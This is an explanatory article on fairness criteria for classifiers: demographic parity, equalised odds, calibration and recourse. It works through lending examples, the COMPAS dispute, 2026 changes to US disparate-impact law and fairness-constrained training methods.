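# Demographic parity, equalised odds, individual fairness and recourse after rejection

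## Classifiers that accept and reject people

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, usually learned by a computer from past records. Lenders use classifiers to decide who gets credit, employers to decide whom to interview, and public agencies to decide who receives a service. Computer scientists have proposed several criteria for a fair classifier. Under demographic parity, groups such as men and women have equal acceptance rates. Under equalised odds, they have equal error rates. Under individual fairness, people who are similar for the task have similar chances of acceptance. A lender can build any of these criteria into the classifier's training.

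All three criteria concern the decision itself, whereas research on recourse examines what a rejected person would have to change to be accepted. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) argued in *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups* that recourse is a separate question from fairness in the decision, and that groups can fare unequally on it too. If equal acceptance rates also ensured equal recourse, anyone setting requirements for lenders would need to require only equal acceptance rates.

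### One lender, two groups of applicants

A bank that receives applications for personal loans holds a list of features, X, for each applicant: income, existing debt, payment history and the amount requested. Each applicant also has a protected attribute, A, a characteristic such as sex, race or age used to compare groups. The true outcome, Y, is 1 if the person would repay the loan and 0 if not. A model turns the features into a score, R, which is higher for people who look more likely to repay, and the bank accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold, t. The decision, Ŷ, is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used essentially this set-up in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, with American FICO credit scores as their case study.

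A classifier can still depend indirectly on the protected attribute when that attribute is left out of its features. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, give the example of a zip code, which often correlates with race. Many innocuous features can also jointly predict group membership quite well. So a bank that wants to know how its classifier treats two groups has to record who belongs to each, even if the classifier never uses that information.

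Suppose now that 100 older and 100 younger people apply, and that we somehow know what each of them would do with the money.

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older, accepted | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Older, rejected | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Younger, accepted | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Younger, rejected | 12 | 54 | 66 |

The acceptance rate is the share of a group that the classifier accepts, here 56% of the older applicants and 34% of the younger. The base rate is the share of a group that is qualified, which here means they would repay. It is 60% for the older applicants and 40% for the younger, and it does not depend on the classifier.

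The other two rates depend on both the decision and the outcome. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the classifier accepts, 48 of 60 among the older applicants (80%) and 28 of 40 among the younger (70%). The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts, 8 of 40 among the older (20%) and 6 of 60 among the younger (10%). In symbols, the true positive rate for group a is Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), and the false positive rate is the same expression with Y = 0. Many credit datasets code default as 1, because default is what the lender wants to predict, so "positive" there means the opposite of what it means here.

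Changing the threshold t changes both rates. If the bank lowers t, it accepts more people who would repay, but also more who would not. Raising t has the opposite effect. To improve one rate without worsening the other, the bank needs a score that better separates the two kinds of applicant.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

No real lender has that table, because a bank learns whether someone repays only by lending to them. In the example, it would observe 90 outcomes and know only the features of the 110 people it turned down. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for evaluating a decision system come from the system one hopes to improve.

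In the example, 48 of the 56 older borrowers the bank accepts repay (86%), as do 28 of the 34 younger ones (82%). A bank that took its borrowers as typical of its applicants would think both groups repay at similarly high rates, when the true base rates are 60% and 40%. The true positive rate is even more misleading. Every qualified person in the bank's records is someone it accepted, so the rate is 100% for both groups whatever the classifier does. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap in true positive rates is always zero when measured only on accepted people, so a bank could report perfect equality on this measure without learning whether it accepts qualified applicants from both groups at the same rate.

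Acceptance rates avoid this problem because they can be computed from counts of who applied and who was accepted, without data on outcomes. This is a practical advantage of demographic parity over any criterion based on error rates, but it has no bearing on which criterion is right.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) shows the size of the distortion in real lending, using data from Monedo, a company that made micro-loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 applications that Monedo accepted in the ordinary way, 39% went bad, meaning that the customer fell behind for at least three consecutive months. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused, and 66% of those went bad. Few lenders run such an experiment. Micro-lending is risky, so the size of the gap shouldn't be assumed to hold for a high-street bank, but selection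 by any reasonably good score would produce a gap in the same direction.

The distortion also affects comparisons between groups. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) used 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 44.9% of them. They compared applicants from socially disadvantaged regions with everyone else. Since nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, they simulated funding decisions and defaults for all applicants from models fitted to the real data, then trained classifiers as if only the funded applicants' outcomes were visible. Every method appeared to treat the two groups more alike when judged on funded applicants alone than it did across all applicants. They measured the difference in average predicted risk, which can be calculated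 without outcomes, so the error came entirely from leaving out the unfunded applicants. The experiment cannot check the assumption behind the simulated defaults, that unfunded applicants behave like funded ones with the same features.

A lender can try to predict the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the resulting error in a group's estimated base rate equals the group's rejection rate times the average error of the predictions for its rejected members. Suppose the bank's predictions overstate repayment among rejected people by ten percentage points in both groups. The older group's estimated base rate rises by 4.4 points (44% of ten) and the younger group's by 6.6 (66% of ten), so a true gap of 20 points appears to be 17.8. The estimated gap shrinks because the bank rejects younger applicants more often, so the same prediction error raises their base rate more.

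Correcting for this requires assumptions about the people who did not receive loans. The usual assumption, which Coston and colleagues adopt, is that among people with identical recorded features, the lender's decision was independent of whether they would repay. This fails whenever a loan officer acts on information outside the record. For example, Kozodoi and colleagues mention that staff may manually reject applicants with a court judgment against them despite a good score. Error rates in lending are therefore estimates, both because the sample is finite and because the lender selected it.

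### What training does, and what a constraint adds

To train a classifier, the bank starts from a file of past cases with known outcomes and a family of candidate rules, for example every rule that adds up the features with some set of weights and compares the total with a threshold. For each candidate one can count how often its decision would have disagreed with the outcome. Training is the search for the candidate with the lowest average error. In the table the classifier makes 38 mistakes in 200 cases (it rejects 24 people who would repay and accepts 14 who would not), an error of 19%. Agarwal and colleagues write the problem as

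minimise err(h) over all h in H,

where H is the family of candidates and err(h) is the probability that candidate h gets a case wrong. The protected attribute appears nowhere in this. If the most accurate candidate happens to accept one group far more often than the other, training will select it all the same.

A constraint narrows the search. The bank still wants the lowest error, but considers only candidates that satisfy a fairness criterion, perhaps with some slack:

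minimise err(h) subject to gap(h) ≤ c.

Here gap(h) could be the difference in acceptance rates, and c the largest difference the bank will tolerate. Suppose there are three candidates. The first has an error of 19% and an acceptance gap of 22 points, as in the table; the second has an error of 22% and a gap of 4 points; the third has an error of 27% and no gap. Ordinary training selects the first because it has the lowest error. If c is 5 points, the first is excluded and the second is selected. If c is zero, only the third is allowed. Agarwal and colleagues give a statistical reason for allowing some gap: the bank measures it on a sample, so a candidate with no gap on past cases may still have one on new cases.

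The alternative is to leave every candidate in the running and charge for unfairness. The bank then minimises the error plus a penalty, for instance

err(h) + λ · gap(h)²,

with the weight λ setting the price. At λ = 0.5 the first of the three candidates still has the lowest total. At λ = 1 the second has overtaken it, and λ has to exceed about 31 before the third comes out ahead. Nothing about λ is meaningful in itself, which makes it an awkward number to defend to a regulator, whereas "no more than five points" is something people can argue about. In the experiments of *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026), the penalty method accordingly runs backwards from the constraint: the researchers retrain the model with a range of weights and keep the smallest one that meets the fairness limits they had set.

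The same work uses a common compromise, penalising the squared difference between the groups' average raw model outputs instead of the difference in their acceptance rates. An acceptance rate changes only when someone crosses the threshold, so it gives the usual training algorithms little information about how to adjust the model. An average output changes smoothly. But two groups can have the same average output and quite different shares above the threshold, so a bank that trains this way still has to count acceptances.

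Constraints and penalties are closely related. Agarwal and colleagues solve the constrained problem by giving each constraint a weight and raising the weights of those that the current classifier violates, so their algorithm in effect finds the λ needed to meet the constraint. Both approaches act during training. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes them from pre-processing, which alters the data before training, and from post-processing, which adjusts a trained model's predictions. Hardt and colleagues use post-processing to change how the bank turns an existing score into decisions for each group.

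### After the rejection

Every constraint so far uses rates, and a rate is the number of people on one side of the threshold divided by another count of people. The table shows that 44 older and 66 younger applicants were on the wrong side, but it does not show how far they were from the threshold.

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) define recourse as a person's ability to obtain the desired decision from a fixed model by changing features they can change, such as income but not age. In their example, a classifier refuses credit to a person with five credit cards and $3,250 of debt, who could obtain approval by going down to three cards or by cutting the debt to $1,000.

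Gupta and colleagues studied how recourse differs between groups. They imagine a person who is refused a small-business loan and advised to double their net worth, while a rejected applicant from another demographic group need only take an inexpensive course in managing money. Both have recourse, but the first needs far more effort to use it. They proposed measuring the difference between groups in the average effort that rejected members would need to gain acceptance, and training classifiers that keep this difference small.

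They compared this proposal with earlier work, in which other researchers had trained classifiers under demographic parity, equalised odds and individual fairness. Recourse, they wrote, is "orthogonal" to those notions, because a fairness criterion applies when the classifier accepts or rejects someone, while the study of recourse is "a post-decision analysis". It makes sense to ask about recourse even where the decisions are unfair in other respects, and equalising recourse changes people's distance from the decision boundary without necessarily changing who gets accepted. They did not prove that recourse is orthogonal to the fairness criteria, and said that the interaction between fair classification and recourse deserved further study.

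"Orthogonal" can have a weaker or a stronger meaning. In the weaker sense, neither fair prediction nor fair recourse guarantees the other. A classifier can satisfy demographic parity and still leave rejected people in one group much further from acceptance than those in another, or it can equalise these distances and accept the groups at very different rates. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) gave this sense its first formal treatment in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* and reached the same conclusion. The two differ, they argue, because studies of fair prediction adjust the classifier while treating people as fixed, whereas studies of recourse keep the classifier fixed and let people act.

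The stronger claim is that imposing a fairness criterion would leave recourse unchanged. This does not follow from the weaker claim, and there is reason to doubt it. A bank that moves from the first of the three candidate classifiers to the second changes who is rejected, and probably also how much the people still rejected must change to be accepted. Average effort among the rejected depends on both, so the gap between groups could narrow or widen, and the timing of the two analyses does not indicate which. The following sections test the weaker claim with formal examples and the stronger one against experiments.

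## Demographic parity and equalised odds

A classifier that can tell good borrowers from bad ones cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds if the groups differ in their base rates.

### What each criterion requires

Write A = 0 for the bank's older applicants and A = 1 for its younger ones. A classifier satisfies demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, if

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

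The true outcome Y does not appear in this equation. The bank may accept 5% of each group or 95%, and it may choose anyone within each group, as long as the two shares match. The decision is statistically independent of the group, so knowing only that the bank accepted an applicant tells you nothing about that applicant's age. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, consider this an advantage because it holds even when features such as zip code act as hidden proxies for the protected attribute.

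Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds as a replacement. It requires

A classifier satisfies equalised odds if Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) for y = 1 and for y = 0, where Ŷ is the prediction, Y is the true outcome and A is group membership.

For y = 1, the equation requires both groups to have the same true positive rate, and for y = 0, the same false positive rate. The decision may now be correlated with age, but only through repayment. Once we know whether a person would repay, knowing their age group doesn't help us predict the bank's decision any further. Acceptance rates can still differ between the groups. The error rates must match, but they can be high or low, so a bank that wrongly refuses half the good borrowers in both groups can satisfy the equation just as one that refuses none of them can.

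Equal opportunity requires only the equation for y = 1. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, but the acceptance rate for people who would default may differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues propose it for decisions with one clearly advantageous outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. Because it is a weaker requirement than equalised odds, it typically reduces the decision-maker's accuracy less.

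The bank's original classifier fails all of these tests, since all three of its rates are higher for the older group.

An auditor can check any of the three criteria from the decisions, the outcomes and the group labels, without seeing the applicants' features or the formula behind the score. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious". This helps when a lender keeps its model secret, but it also means two lenders with very different reasons for their decisions can get identical results.

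### The four-fifths rule and US law in 2026

American regulators have usually compared selection rates by dividing one by the other. Under the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The bank's ratio is 34/56, or 0.61, so an employer with those figures would fall below the threshold. Hardt and colleagues, discussing an earlier attempt to formalise the rule, point out that it differs from demographic parity in using a ratio and in tolerating some inequality in one direction.

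Ratios and differences can rank the same situations in opposite ways. Acceptance rates of 4% and 2% are only two points apart, but their ratio is 0.5, well below the four-fifths threshold. Rates of 90% and 75% are fifteen points apart, but they pass because their ratio is 0.83. The second case looks worse if we count rejections, because the bank rejects 25% of one group and 10% of the other. The result of a ratio test therefore depends on whether we count acceptances or rejections, whereas the difference between the groups is the same size either way.

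The four-fifths rule serves the law of disparate impact, under which, as the National Law Review explains, a neutral practice that falls more harshly on a protected group can be unlawful without proof of intent. During 2026 the federal government abandoned much of that doctrine. In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, dates the test to 1977. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued over the change on 27 May, Consumer Finance Monitor reported. In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination,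 are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets and applies them. It listed the Uniform Guidelines among the faulty interpretations. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations. When the National Law Review described the EEOC's agenda, the agency had not yet issued a final rule rescinding its interpretive parts of the Guidelines; the agenda projected one for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027. Title VII still contains the disparate-impact provision, which only Congress or the courts can remove.

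### Sixty and forty

The bank again has 100 older and 100 younger applicants, of whom 60 and 40 respectively would repay. Within each group, its score ranks everyone who would repay above everyone who would not. The table shows the results of several rules, with the older group's figure first.

| Rule | Accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Mistakes in 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
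| Everyone who would repay | 60, 40 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Best 50 in each group | 50, 50 | 0.83, 1 | 0, 0.17 | 20 |
| Best 60 in each group | 60, 60 | 1, 1 | 0, 0.33 | 20 |
| Best 40 in each group | 40, 40 | 0.67, 1 | 0, 0 | 20 |
| Half of each group by lottery | 50, 50 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 100 |

The perfect classifier meets equalised odds but fails demographic parity by 20 percentage points. It also fails the four-fifths rule, since 40/60 is 0.67. If the bank accepts the best 50 in each group, it reaches parity but refuses ten older people who would have repaid and lends to ten younger people who will not. The true positive rates are then 50/60 for older people and 40/40 for younger people, and the false positive rates are 0/40 and 10/60 respectively.

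Any common acceptance rate between 40% and 60% produces 20 mistakes, but the rate determines who is harmed. At 40%, all the harm falls on the 20 older applicants whom the bank refuses although they would have repaid. At 60%, it falls on the bank and on the 20 younger borrowers who default. Under the ratio version, the bank can accept all 60 qualified older applicants and 48 younger ones, exactly four-fifths as many, and make only eight mistakes.

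The row for the best 60 in each group also shows that demographic parity and equal opportunity are compatible here. Both groups have a true positive rate of 1 and an acceptance rate of 60%. Their false positive rates differ, but equal opportunity does not constrain those.

### Why both criteria rarely hold together

Everyone the bank accepts either would repay or would not, so a group's acceptance rate is a weighted average of its two other rates:

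acceptance rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR,

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. For the older applicants under the original classifier this gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, as it should.

Now suppose equalised odds holds, so that the two groups share one TPR and one FPR. Write p₀ and p₁ for their base rates. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

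difference in acceptance rates = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR).

Demographic parity requires the left side to be zero, so one of the factors on the right must also be zero. Either the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR. If TPR = FPR, people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would default. The lottery in the table and the rules that accept everybody or nobody all meet both criteria this way, without predicting who would repay.

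The formula also gives the size of the conflict. Suppose the bank gives younger applicants the same true and false positive rates as older ones, 80% and 20%. It now accepts 44% of younger applicants instead of 34%, and the gap in acceptance rates shrinks from 22 points to 12 (0.2 × 0.6). The ratio is 44/56, or 0.79, just below four-fifths. If a better score then raises the true positive rate to 95% and lowers the false positive rate to 5% in both groups, the gap grows to 18 points. Under equalised odds, the gap therefore widens as prediction becomes more accurate, up to the full difference in base rates.

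### Calibration and the COMPAS dispute

Another criterion is calibration. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, whatever their group. Predictive parity is a related condition that applies to the decision. It requires that people classified as positive turn out to be positive equally often in each group. Both criteria became prominent through COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from one to ten for their risk of reoffending. Here a "positive" is a defendant classed as high risk, so a false positive is a defendant classed as high risk who does not reoffend.

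ProPublica examined COMPAS risk scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely to have been labelled low-risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Northpointe replied that it satisfied predictive parity, and other researchers showed that it was well calibrated. Chouldechova reanalysed the data, which covered 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, and confirmed the factual claims on both sides. Some of ProPublica's critics had suggested raising the cutoff for "high risk" from four to seven, but the error rates remained unequal when she did so.

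Her explanation is an identity much like the one for acceptance rates. If p is the share of a group who reoffend, and PPV is the share of its high-risk defendants who do, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) is about 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, the false positive rate for black defendants has to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Northpointe could have equalised the error rates only by giving up predictive parity.

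Unequal error rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy with a short penalty for low-risk defendants and a long one for high-risk defendants. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the false positive rates differ by 20 percentage points and the penalties by a year, people who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average in the group with the higher rate.

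Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores that state a probability. They require calibration within each group, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 turn out positive. They also require "balance", which means that positive cases have the same average score in both groups, and so do negative cases. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its positive cases and x that of its negative cases. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to x = p(1 + x − y). Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, so if p differs between them, the equation can hold for both only if x = 0 and y = 1. All three conditions can therefore hold only when the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues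 also show that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, and that the result applies to risk scores assigned by human judges as much as to those assigned by software.

In lending, the same conflict appears when the bank accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default in both groups. Of the older people it accepts, 86% repay, as before, but of the 44 younger people it accepts, only 32 (73%) do. Acceptance no longer indicates the same chance of repayment in both groups, so the bank has a commercial reason to charge its younger borrowers more.

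### Objections to demographic parity

Dwork and colleagues argued that parity is too weak to define fairness, because a decision-maker can satisfy it while treating individuals very unfairly. Suppose the bank accepts the best 50 older applicants and fills its quota of younger ones with 50 people who are certain to default. Acceptance rates are equal, but none of the 40 younger people who would have repaid gets a loan, and the bank's records later show that every younger borrower defaulted. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the bank can then use those records to "justify" discrimination. They mention a milder form in hiring, where firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

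Similar harm can come from ignorance rather than malice. In another of their examples, talented students in one community go into engineering while talented students in the other go into finance. An employer that looks for finance graduates in both may hire at equal rates and still pick the wrong people from the first community. Hardt and colleagues add a statistical cause. A classifier trained on little data about a minority group may select well among the majority and almost at random among the minority, and equal acceptance rates will hide this.

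Parity between groups also does not guarantee fair treatment of the individuals within them. A bank might accept half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants, while every woman it accepts is under forty.

Hardt and colleagues also object that, when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even the perfect classifier, which they say "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". In the table, a bank with a flawless score must make 20 mistakes in 200 cases to satisfy parity.

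Equalised odds addresses several of these problems. The bank that fills its quota with applicants who are certain to default fails the criterion, because its true positive rate is 83% for older applicants and zero for younger ones. A classifier that works well only for the majority also fails. A perfect classifier always passes, and a lender that wants to do well on both the criterion and profit has a reason to collect better data about the group it predicts poorly. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision-maker. Equalised odds is also easy to adopt, because a lender can satisfy it by adjusting the thresholds on its existing score.

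The objection about subgroups still applies to equalised odds. Error rates, like acceptance rates, are averages over a group, so a bank can equalise them between men and women while refusing older women who would repay. Dwork and colleagues drew a more radical conclusion from their examples and proposed comparing individuals, an approach known as individual fairness.

### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

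The case for equalised odds depends on Y accurately recording who was qualified, but Y often measures something else. Kleinberg and colleagues, describing risk tools in criminal justice, define recidivism as future arrest, and arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Some of the difference between 51% and 39% could therefore come from policing, and a tool with equal error rates against arrest records would still carry that part of the difference into its scores.

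The 60/40 example can also show this problem. Suppose 60 people in each group would repay, but earlier lenders wrote off younger borrowers after one late payment while giving older ones time to catch up. The lenders recorded 20 younger borrowers who would have repaid as defaulters, so the recorded base rates are 60% for the older group and 40% for the younger. A classifier that matches these records perfectly accepts 60 older and 40 younger people. It makes no errors when measured against the records, so it satisfies equalised odds, but it accepts every older applicant who would repay and only two-thirds of the younger applicants who would.

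Demographic parity at 60% would make the bank accept twenty more younger people. If its score ranks the wrongly recorded borrowers just above the real defaulters, those borrowers fill the twenty places, and the constraint produces a perfect classifier that appears to make twenty mistakes when checked against the recorded data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) makes this argument for fairness constraints in general. A constraint ordinarily worsens the solution to a training problem, but when the data misrepresent one group, it can counteract the bias and give a classifier that is more accurate on the true population. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) analyses demographic parity specifically, through the most accurate classifier that satisfies it on the biased data.

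The argument needs two assumptions, and either can fail. The first is that the score still picks out the right people. This is plausible if the recording errors affected good younger borrowers at random, since their features would still resemble those of people who repay. It is much less plausible if the errors were concentrated on, say, younger people with irregular incomes, because the model would then learn that irregular income predicts default. In the worst case, the bank has to draw its extra twenty at random from the 60 people listed in the files as defaulters, and would approve about seven good borrowers and thirteen real defaulters. The true positive rate for younger applicants would rise from 67% to 78%, but the bank would make about 27 true mistakes, compared with 20 without parity.

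The other assumption is that the true base rates are equal or nearly equal. If only 50 younger applicants would actually repay, raising the number accepted to 60 means accepting ten more than would repay.

The bank cannot tell from its own figures which criterion to use. Its files would look the same whether the record is right and 40 younger people would repay, or the record is wrong and 60 would. Any criterion that uses only decisions, recorded outcomes and group labels will therefore give the same result in both cases. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that situations we would intuitively judge differently can produce identical statistics, so no test limited to these data (an "oblivious" test) can separate them. To choose between the criteria, someone has to find out how the records came about, for instance by checking how earlier lenders treated late payments.

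Someone can accept that the records are accurate and still defend parity by objecting to the circumstances that produced them. Younger applicants may be less likely to repay because they had less chance to build up savings. Dwork and colleagues criticise parity but set out a version of this argument. On one view of affirmative action, they write, a measure of people's present qualifications does not fully reflect potential that unequal access to resources has left undeveloped, so the strongest members of the disadvantaged group should count as similar to the strongest members of the other. Accepting the best 50 from each group applies this view, because it ranks people against others who had similar opportunities. The argument is easier to accept for university places than for loans, because a student can still develop that potential, while a borrower who defaults is left with the debt and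 a damaged credit record.

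## Training a classifier under demographic parity or equalised odds

A bank that has chosen one of these criteria can build it into the classifier's training, or it can train an ordinary classifier and then adjust the decisions for each group.

### Why acceptance rates are hard to train on

Most training routines improve a classifier in small steps. At each step they calculate the gradient, which is how the error would change if each weight in the score rose slightly, then move the weights in the direction that lowers the error. An acceptance rate changes only when someone crosses the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

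In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) identify a second obstacle, which is that the ratio of acceptance rates is not a convex function of the weights. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so a routine that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest point. If the function is not convex, the routine can get stuck far from the best answer.

The number of mistakes has both defects too, so standard training minimises a substitute. Logistic regression, for example, uses a smooth penalty that grows the more confidently the model is wrong. A fairness constraint is harder to replace this way because it limits the gap between two groups in both directions. If a bowl-shaped curve stands in for each group's acceptance rate, subtracting one group's rate turns its curve upside down. Only a straight line works with either sign, and it approximates a yes/no step poorly.

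Equalised odds may be harder to train for. *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (Bechavod and Ligett, 2017) cites a proof that matching both error rates across groups with a linear classifier takes exponential time in the worst case. Practical methods therefore approximate the criterion, allow some randomness in the decisions, or both.

### The reductions algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues keep the real acceptance rates in the constraint. Since a decision is 1 or 0, a group's acceptance rate is just the average decision over its members, and they write demographic parity as two limits for each group a:

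E[h(X) | A = a] − E[h(X)] ≤ c and E[h(X)] − E[h(X) | A = a] ≤ c.

Here E is an average, h(X) is the classifier's decision and c is the tolerance, so no group's rate may differ from the overall rate by more than c. Equalised odds uses the same averages, taken separately among people who would repay and people who would default. Each average is over a fixed set of people. Calibration and predictive parity do not fit this form because they average over people with a particular score or decision, and that set changes with the classifier.

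Each limit k then gets a price, λₖ, and the prices enter a single expression called the Lagrangian:

L(h, λ) = err(h) + Σₖ λₖ · (vₖ(h) − c),

where vₖ(h) is the left-hand side of limit k. Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game. One player sets the prices and wants L to be high, so it raises the price of whichever limits the current classifier breaks most. The other player chooses the classifier and wants L to be low.

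The second player's move turns out to be an ordinary training problem in which each decision about each person has a cost. For demographic parity, rejecting someone costs 1 if they would repay and 0 otherwise. Accepting someone costs 1 if they would default and 0 otherwise, plus an adjustment of

λₐ/pₐ − Σλ,

where pₐ is the group's share of all applicants, λₐ is the price for exceeding the overall rate minus the price for falling short of it, and Σλ adds up λₐ over the groups.

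In the first round all the multipliers are equal and cancel out, so the bank trains its ordinary classifier. This classifier accepts 45% of applicants overall, with the older group's rate 11 points higher and the younger group's 11 points lower. The algorithm multiplies each breach by a step size, adds the result to a running total for that limit, and makes the multipliers proportional to the exponentials of the totals. With a step size of 5, a cap of 1 on the sum of the multipliers and no tolerance, λ is about 0.2 for the older group and −0.2 for the younger. Each group makes up half of the applicants, so the penalty for accepting an older person rises by 0.4 and the penalty for accepting a younger one falls by 0.4.

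| Applicant | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting | Weight in retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older, would repay | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Older, would default | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Younger, would repay | 1 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Younger, would default | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For retraining, each example's label is the decision with the lower cost, and its weight is the difference between the two costs. Any training routine that accepts weighted examples can do the retraining. In the table, the lower-cost decision still matches the true outcome for everyone, but some labels flip once the adjustment exceeds 1.

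The ordinary classifier's total is now its 38 mistakes plus a penalty of 0.4 × (56 − 34), or 46.8. Another candidate from the earlier example has an error of 22% and a gap of 4 points. Its total is 44 + 0.4 × 4, or 45.6, so retraining selects it. The candidate with no gap makes 54 mistakes, so its total is still too high.

If age is one of the features, these costs amount to separate cut-offs. The bank should accept older people whose chance of repaying is above 70% and younger people whose chance is above 30%, instead of using 50% for both. If age is not a feature, the new weights affect decisions through the features that correlate with age. If 80% of the people with identical features are older, the cut-off for the whole group rises to 62%, including for its younger members. If 80% are younger, it falls to 38%.

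Equalised odds needs penalty weights for each combination of group and outcome. The original classifier accepts 70% of younger people who would repay, against 76% of everyone who would repay. A weight of 0.1 on that shortfall lowers the loss for accepting a younger person who would repay by 0.3 and raises the loss for accepting an older person who would repay by 0.2. The losses for people who would default stay the same.

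### Why the result is a mixture of classifiers

Suppose the bank allows a gap of ten points, but none of its candidate classifiers has a gap of exactly ten. The classifier with a 19% error has a gap of 22 points, and the one with a 22% error has a gap of 4. When the penalty weight λ is below about 0.17, retraining returns the 19% classifier, whose gap is over the limit, so λ goes up. When λ is above that value, retraining returns the 22% classifier, whose gap is below the limit, so λ comes down again. The rounds never settle on one classifier.

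Agarwal and colleagues average the classifiers from all the rounds. For each applicant, the bank picks one of the classifiers at random and uses its decision. If it uses the 19% classifier a third of the time and the 22% classifier otherwise, the expected gap is exactly ten points and the expected error is 21%, one point lower than with the 22% classifier alone. Averaging also solves the mathematical problem by making the search convex, because a mixture's error and acceptance rates are weighted averages of those of its members.

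Under this randomised rule, someone whom the 19% classifier accepts and the 22% classifier refuses has a one-in-three chance of a loan, and may get a different answer from an identical applicant. The rule also has no single boundary from which to measure how far a rejected person is from acceptance. A bank that wants one fixed rule can try a grid of penalties for violating the fairness constraint, train a classifier at each, and keep the best. With two groups, demographic parity needs a one-dimensional grid and equalised odds a two-dimensional one. With four groups, the grids have three and six dimensions, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

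Their guarantee of the lowest error assumes that the retraining step finds the best classifier for the given costs. In their experiments they retrained with logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which minimise a smooth substitute for the error. The yes/no problem therefore remains in the retraining step, but standard software handles it tolerably well there.

### Limiting a covariance

Zafar and colleagues replace acceptance rates with something smooth, each person's signed distance from the decision boundary, d. It is positive for accepted people and negative for rejected ones, and its size shows how far they are from the boundary. They limit its covariance with group membership, z, which is 1 for younger applicants and 0 for older ones:

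−c ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) · dᵢ ≤ c,

where N is the number of applicants and z̄ is the share who are younger. The middle term works out as the product of the two groups' shares and the difference between their average distances. A covariance of zero thus means that both groups are, on average, equally far from the boundary on the same side. For a linear classifier the distance is a weighted sum of the features, so training stays convex and takes hardly more effort than before. The bank needs to know people's ages during training, but not when it decides on an application.

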